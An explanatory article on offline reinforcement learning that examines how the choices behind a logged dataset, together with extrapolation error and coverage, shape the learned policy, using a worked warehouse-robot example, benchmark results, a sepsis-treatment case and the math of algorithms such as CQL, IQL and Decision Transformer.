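# Objectives and biases embedded in logged datasets for offline reinforcement learning

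## What a logged dataset contains and how a policy is learned from it

Offline reinforcement learning (offline RL) trains a decision-making program from a fixed record of past decisions, without new trial and error. The record might be a hospital's treatment histories, the driving logs of a fleet of cars, or the transcripts of a sales desk. A training algorithm uses it to produce a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, which is put to use only after training. An older name for the field is batch reinforcement learning.

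The logged dataset, or log, comes from people pursuing their own goals and programs built for particular purposes. People also decide what to record, how to score it and what to discard. These purposes and decisions are in place before training starts, and they can all affect the learned policy.

### States, actions, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the decision-maker is in a state *s*, takes an action *a*, receives a numerical reward *r*, and moves to a next state *s′*. A policy assigns an action to each state, or a probability to each possible action in that state. The usual model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. That assumption fails when the recorded state leaves out information that affects what happens next.

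The rewards in a logged dataset come from a reward function, which Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes as the measure of how valuable an action is in a given state. A person has to write this function or build it from measurements. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in the widely used tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the reward function defines what the agent should do, and the learning algorithm determines how.

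A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states, actions and rewards, from the start to the end or to the point where recording stopped. Its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps from now adds 7.29 to the return. The aim of reinforcement learning is to find a policy with the highest possible expected return.

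Most algorithms get there by estimating a value function. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. V(s) is the same quantity before the choice of action, averaged over what the policy would do. The two are linked:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected V(s′))

The long-run value of an action equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. A log therefore needs only one tuple (s, a, r, s′) per step. An algorithm can pass value estimates backward between tuples, even when they come from different trajectories. If one trajectory runs from A to B and another from B to C, the algorithm can use the value of C to estimate the value of A, even though no logged trajectory runs from A to C. Researchers call this stitching.

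### Trial and error, copying, and learning from a log

In online reinforcement learning, the current policy acts, the algorithm updates it on the results, and the updated policy collects more data. Some online methods also reuse old experience from a buffer, but they still gather new data as they go. In offline RL, the algorithm learns from one dataset and collects no new data. Whatever made the logged decisions is called the behavior policy. *Learning from the Test* (2026) lists random exploration, hand-written rules, expert demonstrations and previously trained agents among the possibilities. The behavior policy is often a mixture, and often nobody knows exactly what it was. The policy that training produces is called the learned policy.

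Researchers accept this handicap because trial and error can be impractical or dangerous. Levine and colleagues note that clinicians would hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and would not consider using a half-trained one. A sales chatbot that learns by experiment needs an enormous number of conversations with live customers. The danger may be smaller for robots, but a robot cooking in many different homes would need practice in all of them. Old data can replace some of that practice. In their example, a robot might learn to make a soup with onions and carrots from records of an onion and meat soup and a carrot and cucumber soup.

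The simplest way to learn a policy from a log is behavior cloning, which is supervised learning with the state as input and the logged action as the correct answer. It ignores the reward, so it reproduces the behavior policy's mistakes along with its successes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) recommends that any serious offline RL project report it as a baseline. An offline RL policy that does worse than behavior cloning suggests overfitted value estimates or a poor dataset.

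Copying also has a problem that better demonstrations do not fix. Drawing on earlier theory, Levine and colleagues analyze a case in which every label in the log is the optimal action. If the cloned policy errs with probability ε on states like the logged ones and the task lasts H steps, the best possible guarantee on the expected number of mistakes grows with H²ε. If the learner could instead get correct labels for the states it reaches itself, the guarantee would grow with Hε. For a task of 100 steps and an error rate of 1%, those terms are 100 and 1, so the first guarantee allows a mistake at every step. The guarantee is weaker because one mistake carries the policy into a state unlike any in the log, where the 1% error rate no longer applies and further mistakes follow. This is a case of distribution shift, the difference between the situations in the log and those the learned policy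 meets or brings about.

Offline RL uses the same log but also uses the reward column. It can favor the better of two logged actions and join good pieces of mediocre trajectories. In practice the two approaches overlap, because most offline algorithms also keep the policy close to the logged behavior.

### The choices behind a log

Six decisions shape a log before training: who acted, what goal they pursued, what the log records as the state, how the reward is computed, when an episode ends, and which episodes are kept.

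An invented example shows all six. A wheeled robot carries boxes from a shelf to a packing desk. It can take the outer aisle, which is long and empty, or the center aisle, which is short and full of people. The company has a log of 1,000 trajectories. Here are three of them, all made up:

| Trajectory and step | State *s* | Action *a* | Reward *r* | Next state *s′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1 | at shelf, loaded | enter outer aisle | −1 | outer aisle, north end |
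| A, 2 | outer aisle, north end | drive on | −1 | outer aisle, south end |
| A, 3 | outer aisle, south end | drive on | −1 | at desk, loaded |
| A, 4 | at desk, loaded | unload | +10 | at desk, empty |
| B, 1 | at shelf, loaded | enter center aisle | −1 | at desk, loaded |
| B, 2 | at desk, loaded | unload | +10 | at desk, empty |
| C, 1 | at shelf, loaded | enter outer aisle | −1 | outer aisle, north end |
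| C, 2 to 6 | outer aisle, north end | wait | −1 each | outer aisle, north end |

A rule-based controller drove 960 of the 1,000 runs, including A and C, and always took the outer aisle. A human operator drove the other 40 by remote control, and these all look like B. The controller's programmer wanted to keep the robot away from people, while the operator wanted to clear a backlog before the end of a shift.

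The state consists of position and load. The operator could see whether the center aisle was busy, but the log does not record this. The reward labels are −1 per step and +10 when the scanner at the desk registers the box, whether or not the contents are intact. They do not account for people, even though people were the only reason for the controller's route.

Recording stops after six steps. In run C, a pallet blocked the aisle and the recording ended while the robot was still waiting, so it is impossible to tell whether the box arrived. The safety team also deleted every run that ended in an emergency stop. The operator had driven the center aisle 80 times, but 40 of those runs ended in an emergency stop after one step and were deleted.

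Now train on it. Behavior cloning sends the robot down the outer aisle 96 times in 100, because the controller drove 96% of the runs. With γ = 0.9, run A has a return of 4.58 and run B a return of 8. If ten of the 960 outer-aisle runs were blocked like C, the outer aisle averages about 4.5. An offline RL algorithm that trusts these averages will therefore pick the center aisle. (One with strong pessimism, meaning that it gives low estimated value to actions the log supports poorly, might distrust 40 examples and stay with the outer aisle.)

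The preference for the center aisle depended on the safety team's deletions as well as on the reward for speed. With the 40 deleted runs restored, at a return of −1 each, the center aisle averages only 3.5, and the same algorithm with the same reward function chooses the outer aisle. Nothing in the file would reveal that the preference depended on the deletions.

Bista describes real logs from communication networks in which most actions are cautious because rule-based controllers or human operators took them. The reward may arrive late, since engineers measure service quality over a window of time, and it may combine measurements from several systems. The logging policy may also have changed partway through. A policy trained on such a log may have learned a sound control rule, or it may be exploiting patterns left by old operating procedures.

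### The benchmark datasets

Researchers cannot rerun a hospital's last five years with a different data collector, so much of the experimental evidence on offline RL comes from simulators. There, they can control how the log is made and test the learned policy by running it. Two collections of datasets appear often in this literature.

The first is D4RL, which Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, built to cover several ways of collecting data. Its best-known part uses three simulated bodies, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which have to learn to move forward. For each body there are datasets of different quality:

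| Dataset | How it was made | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial settings, never trained | 1 million |
| medium | a policy trained online, with training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything in the training buffer up to the point where the policy reached medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert and lower-quality data | 2 million |
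| expert | runs of a policy trained to a high level, borrowed from earlier work | not in the size table |

The medium dataset contains the output of one frozen, mediocre policy. The medium-replay dataset contains everything collected during that policy's training, so it mixes data from many policies, including poor early ones.

A dataset's label is a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it. Fu and colleagues report results on a normalized scale, where 0 is the average return of uniformly random actions and 100 is that of an expert. On HalfCheetah, behavior cloning scored 2.1 from the random dataset, 36.1 from medium, 38.4 from medium-replay and 35.8 from medium-expert, so adding a million steps of expert data to the medium set made no visible difference. On Hopper, the same addition raised the score from 29.0 to 111.9. These scores are averages over only three training runs, so small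 differences mean little, but the Hopper gain is large.

D4RL also has mazes in which a simulated four-legged "ant" must reach a goal. In some of the maze datasets, the ant had been walking to other places, chosen by hand or at random. On the medium maze with hand-picked destinations, behavior cloning scored 0, while conservative Q-learning, an offline RL algorithm, scored 61.2. The data contained no complete solution to copy, but the reward for reaching the goal let conservative Q-learning pick out the useful parts of the recorded walks.

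*OGBench* (2024) takes this further. Its main tasks are goal-conditioned: the policy receives a target state along with the current one, and a single policy has to serve many targets. For each maze a controller steers a body that can already walk, and the steering differs by dataset:

- In *navigate*, a noisy expert policy travels to one randomly chosen goal after another.
- In *stitch*, each trajectory also reaches its goal, but covers at most four cells of the maze. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) notes that at test time start and goal can be up to 30 apart in the giant maze, so a policy has to join many short trips.
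- In *explore*, the body gets a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of noise on top. The trajectories are very poor as examples of reaching anything, but together they have high coverage, meaning that they represent much of what another policy would visit.

There is also a *play* type for robot-arm tasks, in which scripted policies handle objects in no useful order.

In the large ant maze, goal-conditioned behavior cloning succeeded 24% of the time after training on navigate, 3% on stitch and 0% on explore. Hierarchical implicit Q-learning, a stronger method that first picks an intermediate goal and then the movements toward it, reached 91%, 67% and 4%. In *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026) reached 91%, 86% and 72% on the same three datasets with a method that estimates distance to the goal on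 several time scales at once. The explore log therefore contained most of what the policy needed, and a failure on a log may be due to the algorithm rather than the data. The way the data were collected still matters, because the distances this method learns depend on the policy that generated the dataset, which the paper lists as an open problem.

OGBench also comes in single-task versions, which fix one goal and relabel the existing trajectories with a reward for reaching it. Every environment has five such goals, so the same recorded behavior is paired with five reward functions. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026), which uses 50 of these tasks, points out that a policy cloned from this data is only a prior over behavior, not a solution to any particular task. In the D4RL locomotion sets, by contrast, the reward function stays the same from random to expert, and only the source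 of the actions changes.

The central question about any policy trained from a log is which of its features come from the reward and which come from how the data was produced. Comparisons of this kind make that question testable. If the same algorithm, trained on the same trajectories, produces policies that head for five different goals, the difference must come from the reward. Features that all five policies share, such as a gait, are harder to attribute to the data because the policies also share a body, a simulator and an algorithm. Outside a benchmark, there is usually only one log, with one reward column.

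## Actions that the log rarely or never contains

In the warehouse log, no robot turns from the outer aisle into the loading bay. A policy trained by behavior cloning would almost never make that turn either. An offline RL algorithm that estimates values may well choose it, because the log has no data to correct an estimate that is too high.

### How one wrong estimate spreads

Q-learning, the basis of many offline algorithms, estimates the value of the best possible behavior instead of the logged behavior. For each logged tuple (s, a, r, s′) it computes a target

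y = r + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

and moves its estimate of Q(s, a) toward y. The reward and the next state come from the log, but the action a′ need not. The maximum runs over every action available in s′, including those that nobody ever took there. A neural network produces a number for these actions too, by extrapolating from the logged ones. As Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, point out, training never directly minimizes the error on such actions. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, called the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

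Suppose the loading bay is a dead end where the robot gets stuck and loses 1 point per step forever. With γ = 0.9, turning into it is worth −10. The network has seen only successful driving at the south end of the aisle and estimates 15. All other estimates start out correct (this leaves aside the blocked and the deleted runs):

| State | Action | In the log? | Correct value | Estimate at start | After one update | After two updates |
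|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outer aisle, south end | turn into loading bay | no | −10 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| outer aisle, south end | drive on | yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| outer aisle, north end | drive on | yes | 6.2 | 6.2 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| at shelf, loaded | enter outer aisle | yes | 4.58 | 4.58 | 4.58 | 10.25 |
| at shelf, loaded | enter center aisle | yes | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

In the first update, the maximum at the south end is 15 rather than 8, so the target for the north end becomes −1 + 0.9 × 15 = 12.5. In the second, the target for entering the outer aisle becomes −1 + 0.9 × 12.5 = 10.25. The outer aisle now looks better than the center aisle, so the learned policy sends the robot down it and into the loading bay, even though every reward in the log is correct. The log contains more than 900 examples of each of the two actions whose estimates went wrong, so having many examples of an action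 does not protect its estimate from errors further along the route.

This can happen even if the network is not biased toward high values. If five unlogged actions are all worth 5 and the estimates are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, the average is correct, but the maximum is 8. Online Q-learning has the same weakness, as Bista notes, but an online robot would try the bay, record the penalties and lower its estimate. Offline, the robot cannot try the bay, so the estimate stays at 15.

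This is an earlier stage of the distribution shift described in the previous section. During training, every next state comes from the log, so only the actions can be unfamiliar. Once the robot acts on the learned policy, it also reaches unfamiliar states, such as those inside the loading bay, where the log contains no actions and every estimate is a guess.

Longer tasks allow larger errors. Levine and colleagues cite a proof that, in the worst case, the error of any offline method grows with the square of the number of steps. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025), an introduction to the theory of offline RL, describes tasks that are harder still. In these tasks, *d* numerical features describe each state and action, and the data vary in all *d* of them, which would normally be enough for supervised learning. Any algorithm still needs on the order of (d/2)^H samples for a task of H steps, or about 95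 trillion with 10 features and 20 steps. Theorists built these tasks to be hard, so the figures are not typical.

In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training the algorithms of the time on Atari data from a single behavior policy. The existing algorithms performed worse than the policy that had produced the data. The algorithms that did best also had the most stable value estimates.

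### Measuring how well a log covers a policy

Theorists describe the mismatch between a log and a policy with the concentrability coefficient. For a target policy π it is

C(π) = max over (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

where d(s, a) is how often π would visit a state-action pair and μ(s, a) is how often the data distribution produces it. Che computes the ratio separately for each step of the task and takes the largest.

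In the warehouse log, 4% of the runs enter the center aisle at the first step. A policy that always enters it has a ratio of 1/0.04 = 25 at that step. The ratio is also 25 at the second step, because only those 4% of runs are already unloading at the desk, so C = 25. For a policy that chooses each aisle half the time, C = 0.5/0.04 = 12.5. For a policy that always takes the outer aisle and drives on, C is just over 1. When C = 25, 1,000 logged runs contain about as many examples of the least-covered decision as 40 runs of the policy itself.

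For the policy that turns into the loading bay, the denominator is 0 and C is infinite. The action is outside the support of the log, and more runs by the same controller and operator would not add any examples of it. Any value that an algorithm gives to it depends on an assumption about how actions resemble each other. An action can also be missing by chance. If a behavior policy takes it once in 1,000 runs on average, a log of 1,000 runs has a 37% chance of not containing it. C is then large but finite, and more logging would help. The log looks the same in both cases, and C is often unknown because the exact behavior policy is often unknown.

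A stricter version of the condition requires one finite bound that holds for every possible policy. Che explains why this is rarely practical. In a game like Go, some policy can reach almost any position. Data spread evenly over all state-action pairs would satisfy the condition, but the coefficient and the amount of data needed would both grow with the number of states. Theorists therefore often require only that the log cover one good policy. The learned policy then only has to do about as well as that one.

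Even a log that covers the best policy can be insufficient. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs a task in which the first action leads, through one of many intermediate states, to one of two final states, each offering a reward of 1. In one final state, the logged action earns the reward. The best policy goes to this state and has a coefficient of at most 2. In the other, the action that earns the reward is missing from the log, and the data do not show which of two candidates it is.

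Finding out which first action leads there is hard because the log consists of separate steps. The learner can look for a small difference Δ in the first reward, which takes about 1/Δ² samples, or wait until the same intermediate state appears in two different tuples, which takes about √S samples when there are S states. With Δ = 0.01 and 100 million states, either method takes roughly 10,000 samples, even if the log covers the best policy well and the learner knows that one of four given value functions is correct.

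### Minimal treatment for the sickest patients

The best-known practical example comes from intensive care. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a suspected infection with organ dysfunction. The records contain 47 features per patient, including vital signs and laboratory results, grouped into 4-hour steps. At each step the policy chooses a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. Each dose is either none or one of the four quartiles of the doses that physicians had given, so there are 25 possible treatments. The reward is 0 until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if not.

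A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on these records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the most severe organ failure. Gottesman and colleagues call this clinically senseless and attribute it to the lack of data on equally sick patients who went untreated. Doctors treat most patients this sick aggressively, and many die anyway, so the logged treatments have low values. Without evidence that withholding treatment is worse, the algorithm can rate it higher.

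An unlogged action can rank highest with only a modest estimated value if the estimates for the logged actions are low enough. In an invented example, survival is worth +100 and death −100, and half of the sickest patients die despite treatment, so their logged treatments average 0. The patients who received neither fluid nor vasopressor were mostly mild cases, and 90% of them survived, for an average of +80. A network that extrapolates even slightly from the mild cases to the severe ones will estimate the value of "no treatment" for the sickest patients at above 0, and so rank it above the treatments in the log.

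Doctors were trying to save the sickest patients, so they left no record of what happens to such patients without treatment. The reward did not cause this gap, since survival is what doctors and patients want. The gap appears only when dose and severity are considered together. Counting how often each treatment occurs would not have revealed it, because the dose levels are quartiles and each nonzero level is therefore common in the records as a whole.

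The definition of the actions and states also affects what the algorithm recommends. In another test, Gottesman and colleagues allowed the algorithm to decide only when to intubate a patient. It recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, because this was the only way it could respond to a patient who needed more care. The excess disappeared when the algorithm could also choose fluids and vasopressors.

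The researchers also simplified the patient's state by sorting all measurements into 100 clusters. When they repeated the clustering from other random starting points, the new policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original fell to 14%. The data contained about 250,000 steps, or about 13 per patient. With 100 clusters and 25 treatments, that averages about 100 examples per combination of cluster and treatment, or 50 with 200 clusters, but rare combinations have far fewer.

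### Logs made by cautious and by reckless policies

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark of simulated tasks in which they set the behavior policy's attitude to risk. They trained each behavior policy on a weighted average of possible outcomes. The risk-seeking setting gives outcomes above this average nine times the weight of those below it, the risk-averse setting reverses the weights, and a neutral setting lies in between.

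One of Chenreddy and Delage's tasks is to decide when to replace a machine that wears out over ten states. A risk-averse policy replaces the machine early to avoid a breakdown, so its log contains little data on worn machines. A risk-seeking policy keeps the machine running to save money, so its log contains plenty. They argue that such gaps can persist in large datasets, because the same policy keeps avoiding the same situations as more data are collected.

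In the results, however, the amount of data mattered more than the attitude to risk. On RiverSwim, another small task, the behavior policies scored 5 on a scale where 100 is optimal. Policies learned from 10 logged steps per state scored between 47 and 60, depending on how the algorithm handled uncertainty, and those learned from 1,000 steps per state scored 99 or 100. Averaged over dataset sizes, one of the paper's main methods scored 87 on both risk-seeking and neutral data and 84 on risk-averse data, but scores varied much more within each group than between groups.

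The way Chenreddy and Delage collected the data probably explains part of this. Their behavior policies, unlike clinicians in a hospital, took a random action 10% of the time, so every action had some chance of appearing in every state they visited. Coverage was thin, but more data could fill it in.

### Good trajectories or varied ones

Someone choosing between logs has to decide whether it is better to have good decisions or many different ones. Schweighofer, Dinu and colleagues proposed a measure for each in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Trajectory quality (TQ) is the average return of the log, rescaled:

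TQ = (average return of the log − average return of a minimal policy) / (average return of an expert − average return of a minimal policy)

State-action coverage (SACo) compares the number of distinct state-action pairs with that in a reference log of the same size:

SACo = distinct pairs in the log / distinct pairs in the reference log

The warehouse log has an average return of about 4.6. If random driving averages −2 and the best policy 8, TQ is 6.6/10 = 0.66. The three kinds of run contain six distinct state-action pairs, so if a more exploratory log of the same size had twelve, SACo would be 0.5. SACo gives a pair that occurs once the same weight as one that occurs 900 times, and it doesn't measure whether a good policy would ever need that pair. TQ depends on the reward labels, which don't account for people, so the runs through the crowded center aisle raise it.

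Schweighofer and colleagues created 150 datasets from six simple simulated tasks. Each dataset came from a random policy, an expert, an expert that made random mistakes, a mix of random and expert data, or everything a policy did during its own training. They trained nine algorithms on every dataset, five times each. Behavior cloning did well only with high TQ. Plain Q-learning with neural networks, which does nothing to avoid unlogged actions, needed high SACo. Algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behavior did well if either measure was high or both were moderate. They scored each run by the best policy from any point in training, which they found by testing in the simulator, so someone who has only a log cannot select a policy this way.

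In a grid world experiment in *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020), plain Q-learning failed on expert data and succeeded on random data. If an expert always takes the same action in a given state, the log contains only one action for that state, and the learner has to extrapolate the value of every other action. Random data includes many actions, but only in the states that random behavior can reach.

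Newer studies reach different conclusions about which property matters more. Van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025), in *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, studied factory scheduling, where a policy assigns operations to machines to finish all jobs as early as possible. They trained an offline algorithm on schedules from simple dispatching rules, a genetic algorithm (which improves schedules by recombining good ones), both together, and random choices.

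Random data produced the best policy, whose schedules were on average 10.7% longer than the best known. The policy learned from the genetic algorithm's much better schedules averaged 13.1% longer. Behavior cloning, however, did better on the genetic algorithm's data (13.9%) than on random data (21.9%). Across datasets, higher state-action coverage (SACo) was associated with shorter schedules (a rank correlation of −0.946 with the excess length), while trajectory quality (TQ) had no clear relationship with excess length (0.157).

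Van Remmerden and colleagues attribute this to two features of scheduling. Each assignment's reward measures exactly how much it delays the finish, so even a bad schedule contains accurate information about each step. Every schedule also has the same number of steps, so random choices reach the late stages as reliably as good ones do. A random player of an Atari game soon loses, so its log contains nothing about the later stages.

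They tested the explanation by removing these features one at a time, on smaller problems. The table gives the average excess length in percent, so lower is better:

| Source of the training data | Unchanged | Runs cut off at random | Every delay penalized by 1 | Reward only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispatching rules | 11.9 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 13.7 |
| genetic algorithm | 11.9 | 38.0 | 17.6 | 12.9 |
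| both | 11.9 | 33.8 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
| random choices | 11.6 | 39.1 | 20.5 | 13.7 |

In all three altered versions, random data lost their advantage and came last or tied for last. The advantage had been small on these problems, less than the typical variation between training runs. Some of the later gaps are also within that variation, but random data did clearly worse than the dispatching rules when runs were cut off.

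*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hidaoui, Ebead and colleagues, September 2026) gives more support to data quality. Hidaoui and colleagues trained policies for teams of simulated warehouse robots on data from the training history of an online policy. They compared the first two-thirds of that history, when the online policy was still poor, with the final third. The better trajectories improved results on the tasks in the training set, but only marginally on new warehouse layouts and team sizes. The poor trajectories gave the worst results on both. They recommend using mostly good trajectories and keeping a few bad ones as negative examples.

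The rules of the two tasks may explain much of the disagreement. In the robot warehouse, an episode ends as soon as two robots collide, and the only reward is +1 for a delivery. A poor policy is therefore likely to produce short runs with few rewards, much as in the altered scheduling problems where random data did badly. Hidaoui and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

Their main finding is that a different kind of coverage, including more tasks in the data, improved performance on new tasks. Across four simulated environments, training on several tasks instead of one multiplied the average score on unseen tasks by between 1.3 and 5.4. Adding more data from the same warehouse tasks improved performance on those tasks but hardly helped on new ones.

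The best algorithm also differed from log to log. Scores were scaled so that 1 matched the online policy that had supplied the data. On the unseen robot-warehouse tasks, where the data varied most in quality, conservative Q-learning scored 0.62 and behavior cloning 0.42. In a food-gathering environment, the online policy had quickly become nearly perfect, so most of the log showed expert behavior. There, behavior cloning scored 0.80 and conservative Q-learning 0.56.

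## How offline algorithms keep the policy close to past behavior

Offline algorithms usually guard against bad value estimates by keeping the learned policy close to the logged actions, where there are data to correct the estimates. This limits the damage from extrapolation error, but it also carries the behavior policy's habits into the learned policy, whether or not those habits earn any reward.

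### The KL-constrained policy

One common constraint, which Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe in a critique of reinforcement learning for medical treatment, charges the policy for departing from the behavior policy. In each state, the learned policy π maximizes

Σ π(a) Q(a) − τ × KL(π‖β)

where β is the behavior policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from β:

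KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / β(a))

The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical and infinite if π takes an action that β never takes. The temperature τ determines how heavily π is penalized for diverging from β.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the optimum this gains nothing, so the quantity

Q(a) − τ × log(π(a) / β(a))

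must have the same value *c* for every action that π takes. Solving for π(a) gives β(a) × exp((Q(a) − c)/τ), and because *c* is the same for all actions,

π(a) ∝ β(a) × exp(Q(a)/τ)

The learned policy is the behavior policy, reweighted by estimated value and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the behavior policy takes a worse action (Q = 1) 90% of the time and a better one (Q = 2) 10% of the time. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.9 × e¹ = 2.45 and 0.1 × e² = 0.74, so the learned policy takes the better action 0.74/3.19 = 23% of the time. Other temperatures give:

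| Temperature τ | How often the learned policy takes the better action |
|---|---|
| very high | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.5 | 45% |
| 0.25 | 86% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% |

Now add a third action with Q = 10 that nobody ever took. Its weight is 0 × exp(10/τ), which is 0 at every temperature. (In practice a neural network approximates these probabilities, and may give an unlogged action a small one.)

Equivalently, the policy maximizes the average of Q(a) + τ × log β(a), plus a bonus for randomness. The log β(a) term is a second reward function that favors actions the behavior policy took often. In the example with τ = 1, the worse action scores 1 point lower on value but log 9 ≈ 2.2 points higher on this term, because the behavior policy chose it nine times as often.

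In the warehouse log, the outer aisle accounts for 96% of the runs, with an average return of 4.5, and the center aisle accounts for 4%, with an average return of 8. Raising τ from 1 to 2 reduces how often the learned policy takes the center aisle from 58% to 19%. The reward labels don't account for people, so the controller's habit of taking the outer aisle is the only thing in the log that steers the robot away from them. The constraint that keeps the policy close to this habit would also preserve a detour that served no purpose.

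*Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for language models uses the same kind of objective, with the pretrained model in place of the behavior policy.

### Four algorithms and what they take from the log

**TD3+BC** adds a copying term to TD3, an online algorithm that trains a policy to output the action with the highest estimated value. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, changed a single line of TD3's policy update, so that the policy maximizes

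λ × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²

where *a* is the logged action. With a small λ, this is nearly behavior cloning.

Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) prove in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* that the squared distance pulls the policy toward the average of the actions logged in a state. That average can be an action that nobody took. For example, if half the drivers in a log steered left around an obstacle and half steered right, the average action is to drive straight into it.

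*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that this pull keeps the policy short of the best action for any finite λ. The value curve is flat near the best action, so a small move toward the logged action barely lowers the value but still reduces the penalty. In the paper's test task, the best action is (0, 0), value falls with the squared distance from it, and the logged actions center on (2, 2). The formula above then puts the policy at (1, 1) for λ = 1 and at (0.2, 0.2) for λ = 9.

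The paper's remedy is to replace some logged actions with ones that have higher estimated value and copy those instead. This raised TD3+BC's score from 98.0 to 111.6 on Hopper medium-expert, but only from 48.3 to 49.5 on HalfCheetah medium.

**Conservative Q-learning (CQL)** changes the value estimates instead of adding a copying term. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

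α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the logged actions)

Training lowers the estimates for actions that the current policy favors and raises them for actions in the log. This is how CQL puts pessimism into practice. If the estimates are stored in a table instead of a network, the result for each action is

Q(a) = usual target − α × (π(a)/β(a) − 1)

In the 90/10 example, a policy that always picks the better action has a ratio of 1/0.1 = 10 for that action, so its estimate falls by 9α, while the worse action's estimate rises by α. With α = 0.05, the estimates are 1.55 and 1.05, so the better action still ranks higher. With α = 0.2, they are 0.2 and 1.2, and the order is reversed. The penalty shrinks as the policy moves back toward the logged behavior, and at α = 0.2 the two estimates are equal when the policy picks the better action 55% of the time.

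CQL's penalty depends on how often the behavior policy chose an action compared with its alternatives, not on how much data there is about the action. An algorithm could instead subtract an amount proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples. With ten times as much data, that deduction would shrink by about two-thirds, but CQL's penalty would stay the same unless someone lowered α. Kumar and colleagues show that the α needed for their guarantee falls as the data grow.

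If α is large enough, these methods guarantee that the policy's average estimated value does not exceed its true value. The guarantee does not cover individual actions, so common logged actions may still be overrated. *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such methods can also rank promising actions wrongly.

**Implicit Q-learning (IQL)** never uses the value of an unlogged action, so the estimate of 15 for the loading bay would not enter a training target. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) replaces the maximum over all actions with an expectile of the logged actions' values. An expectile is a lopsided average in which, at level 0.9, values above the estimate get nine times the weight of values below it.

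In the 90/10 example, the expectile is 1.1 at level 0.5 (the ordinary average), 1.5 at level 0.9 and 1.92 at level 0.99. As the level approaches 1, the expectile approaches 2, the value of the best logged action. At any level below 1, the rarity of the better action lowers the estimate. The best level depends on the task and the dataset, and *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) describes choosing the level without new interaction as a key challenge.

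IQL then learns its policy by weighted behavior cloning, which gives more weight to logged actions with above-average value. The weights are exponential, as in the KL solution, so how often the behavior policy took each action influences both the values and the final policy.

**Decision Transformer** (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) is a sequence model, built like a language model, that predicts the next action from past states, past actions and a desired return. It has no value function. During training, the desired return is the actual return from the rest of the logged trajectory. An operator using the trained model enters a high desired return instead.

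By Bayes' rule, a perfect model of this kind would choose each action with a probability proportional to

β(a) × (probability of the desired return after action a)

The behavior policy is again a factor, so an unlogged action again gets zero probability. The other factor does not distinguish skill from luck. Suppose one action always returns 5, and another returns 10 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. A model conditioned on a return of 10 will choose the second action, even though its average return is only 1.

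Decision Transformer does very poorly on tasks that require stitching together parts of different trajectories, according to Kostrikov and colleagues. If no single trajectory earned the desired return, the log contains no example of which actions to take to earn it.

How the reward is recorded can decide which of these algorithms does best. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained three of them on logs of a simulated four-legged walker. One version kept the reward at every step. The other gave a reward of 1 to the quarter of trajectories with the highest returns and 0 to the rest. On the medium-expert data, the scores were:

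| Algorithm | Reward at every step | Reward for the top quarter only |
|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 90.2 | 120.6 |
| CQL | 107.0 | 103.4 |
| IQL | 124.2 | 86.0 |

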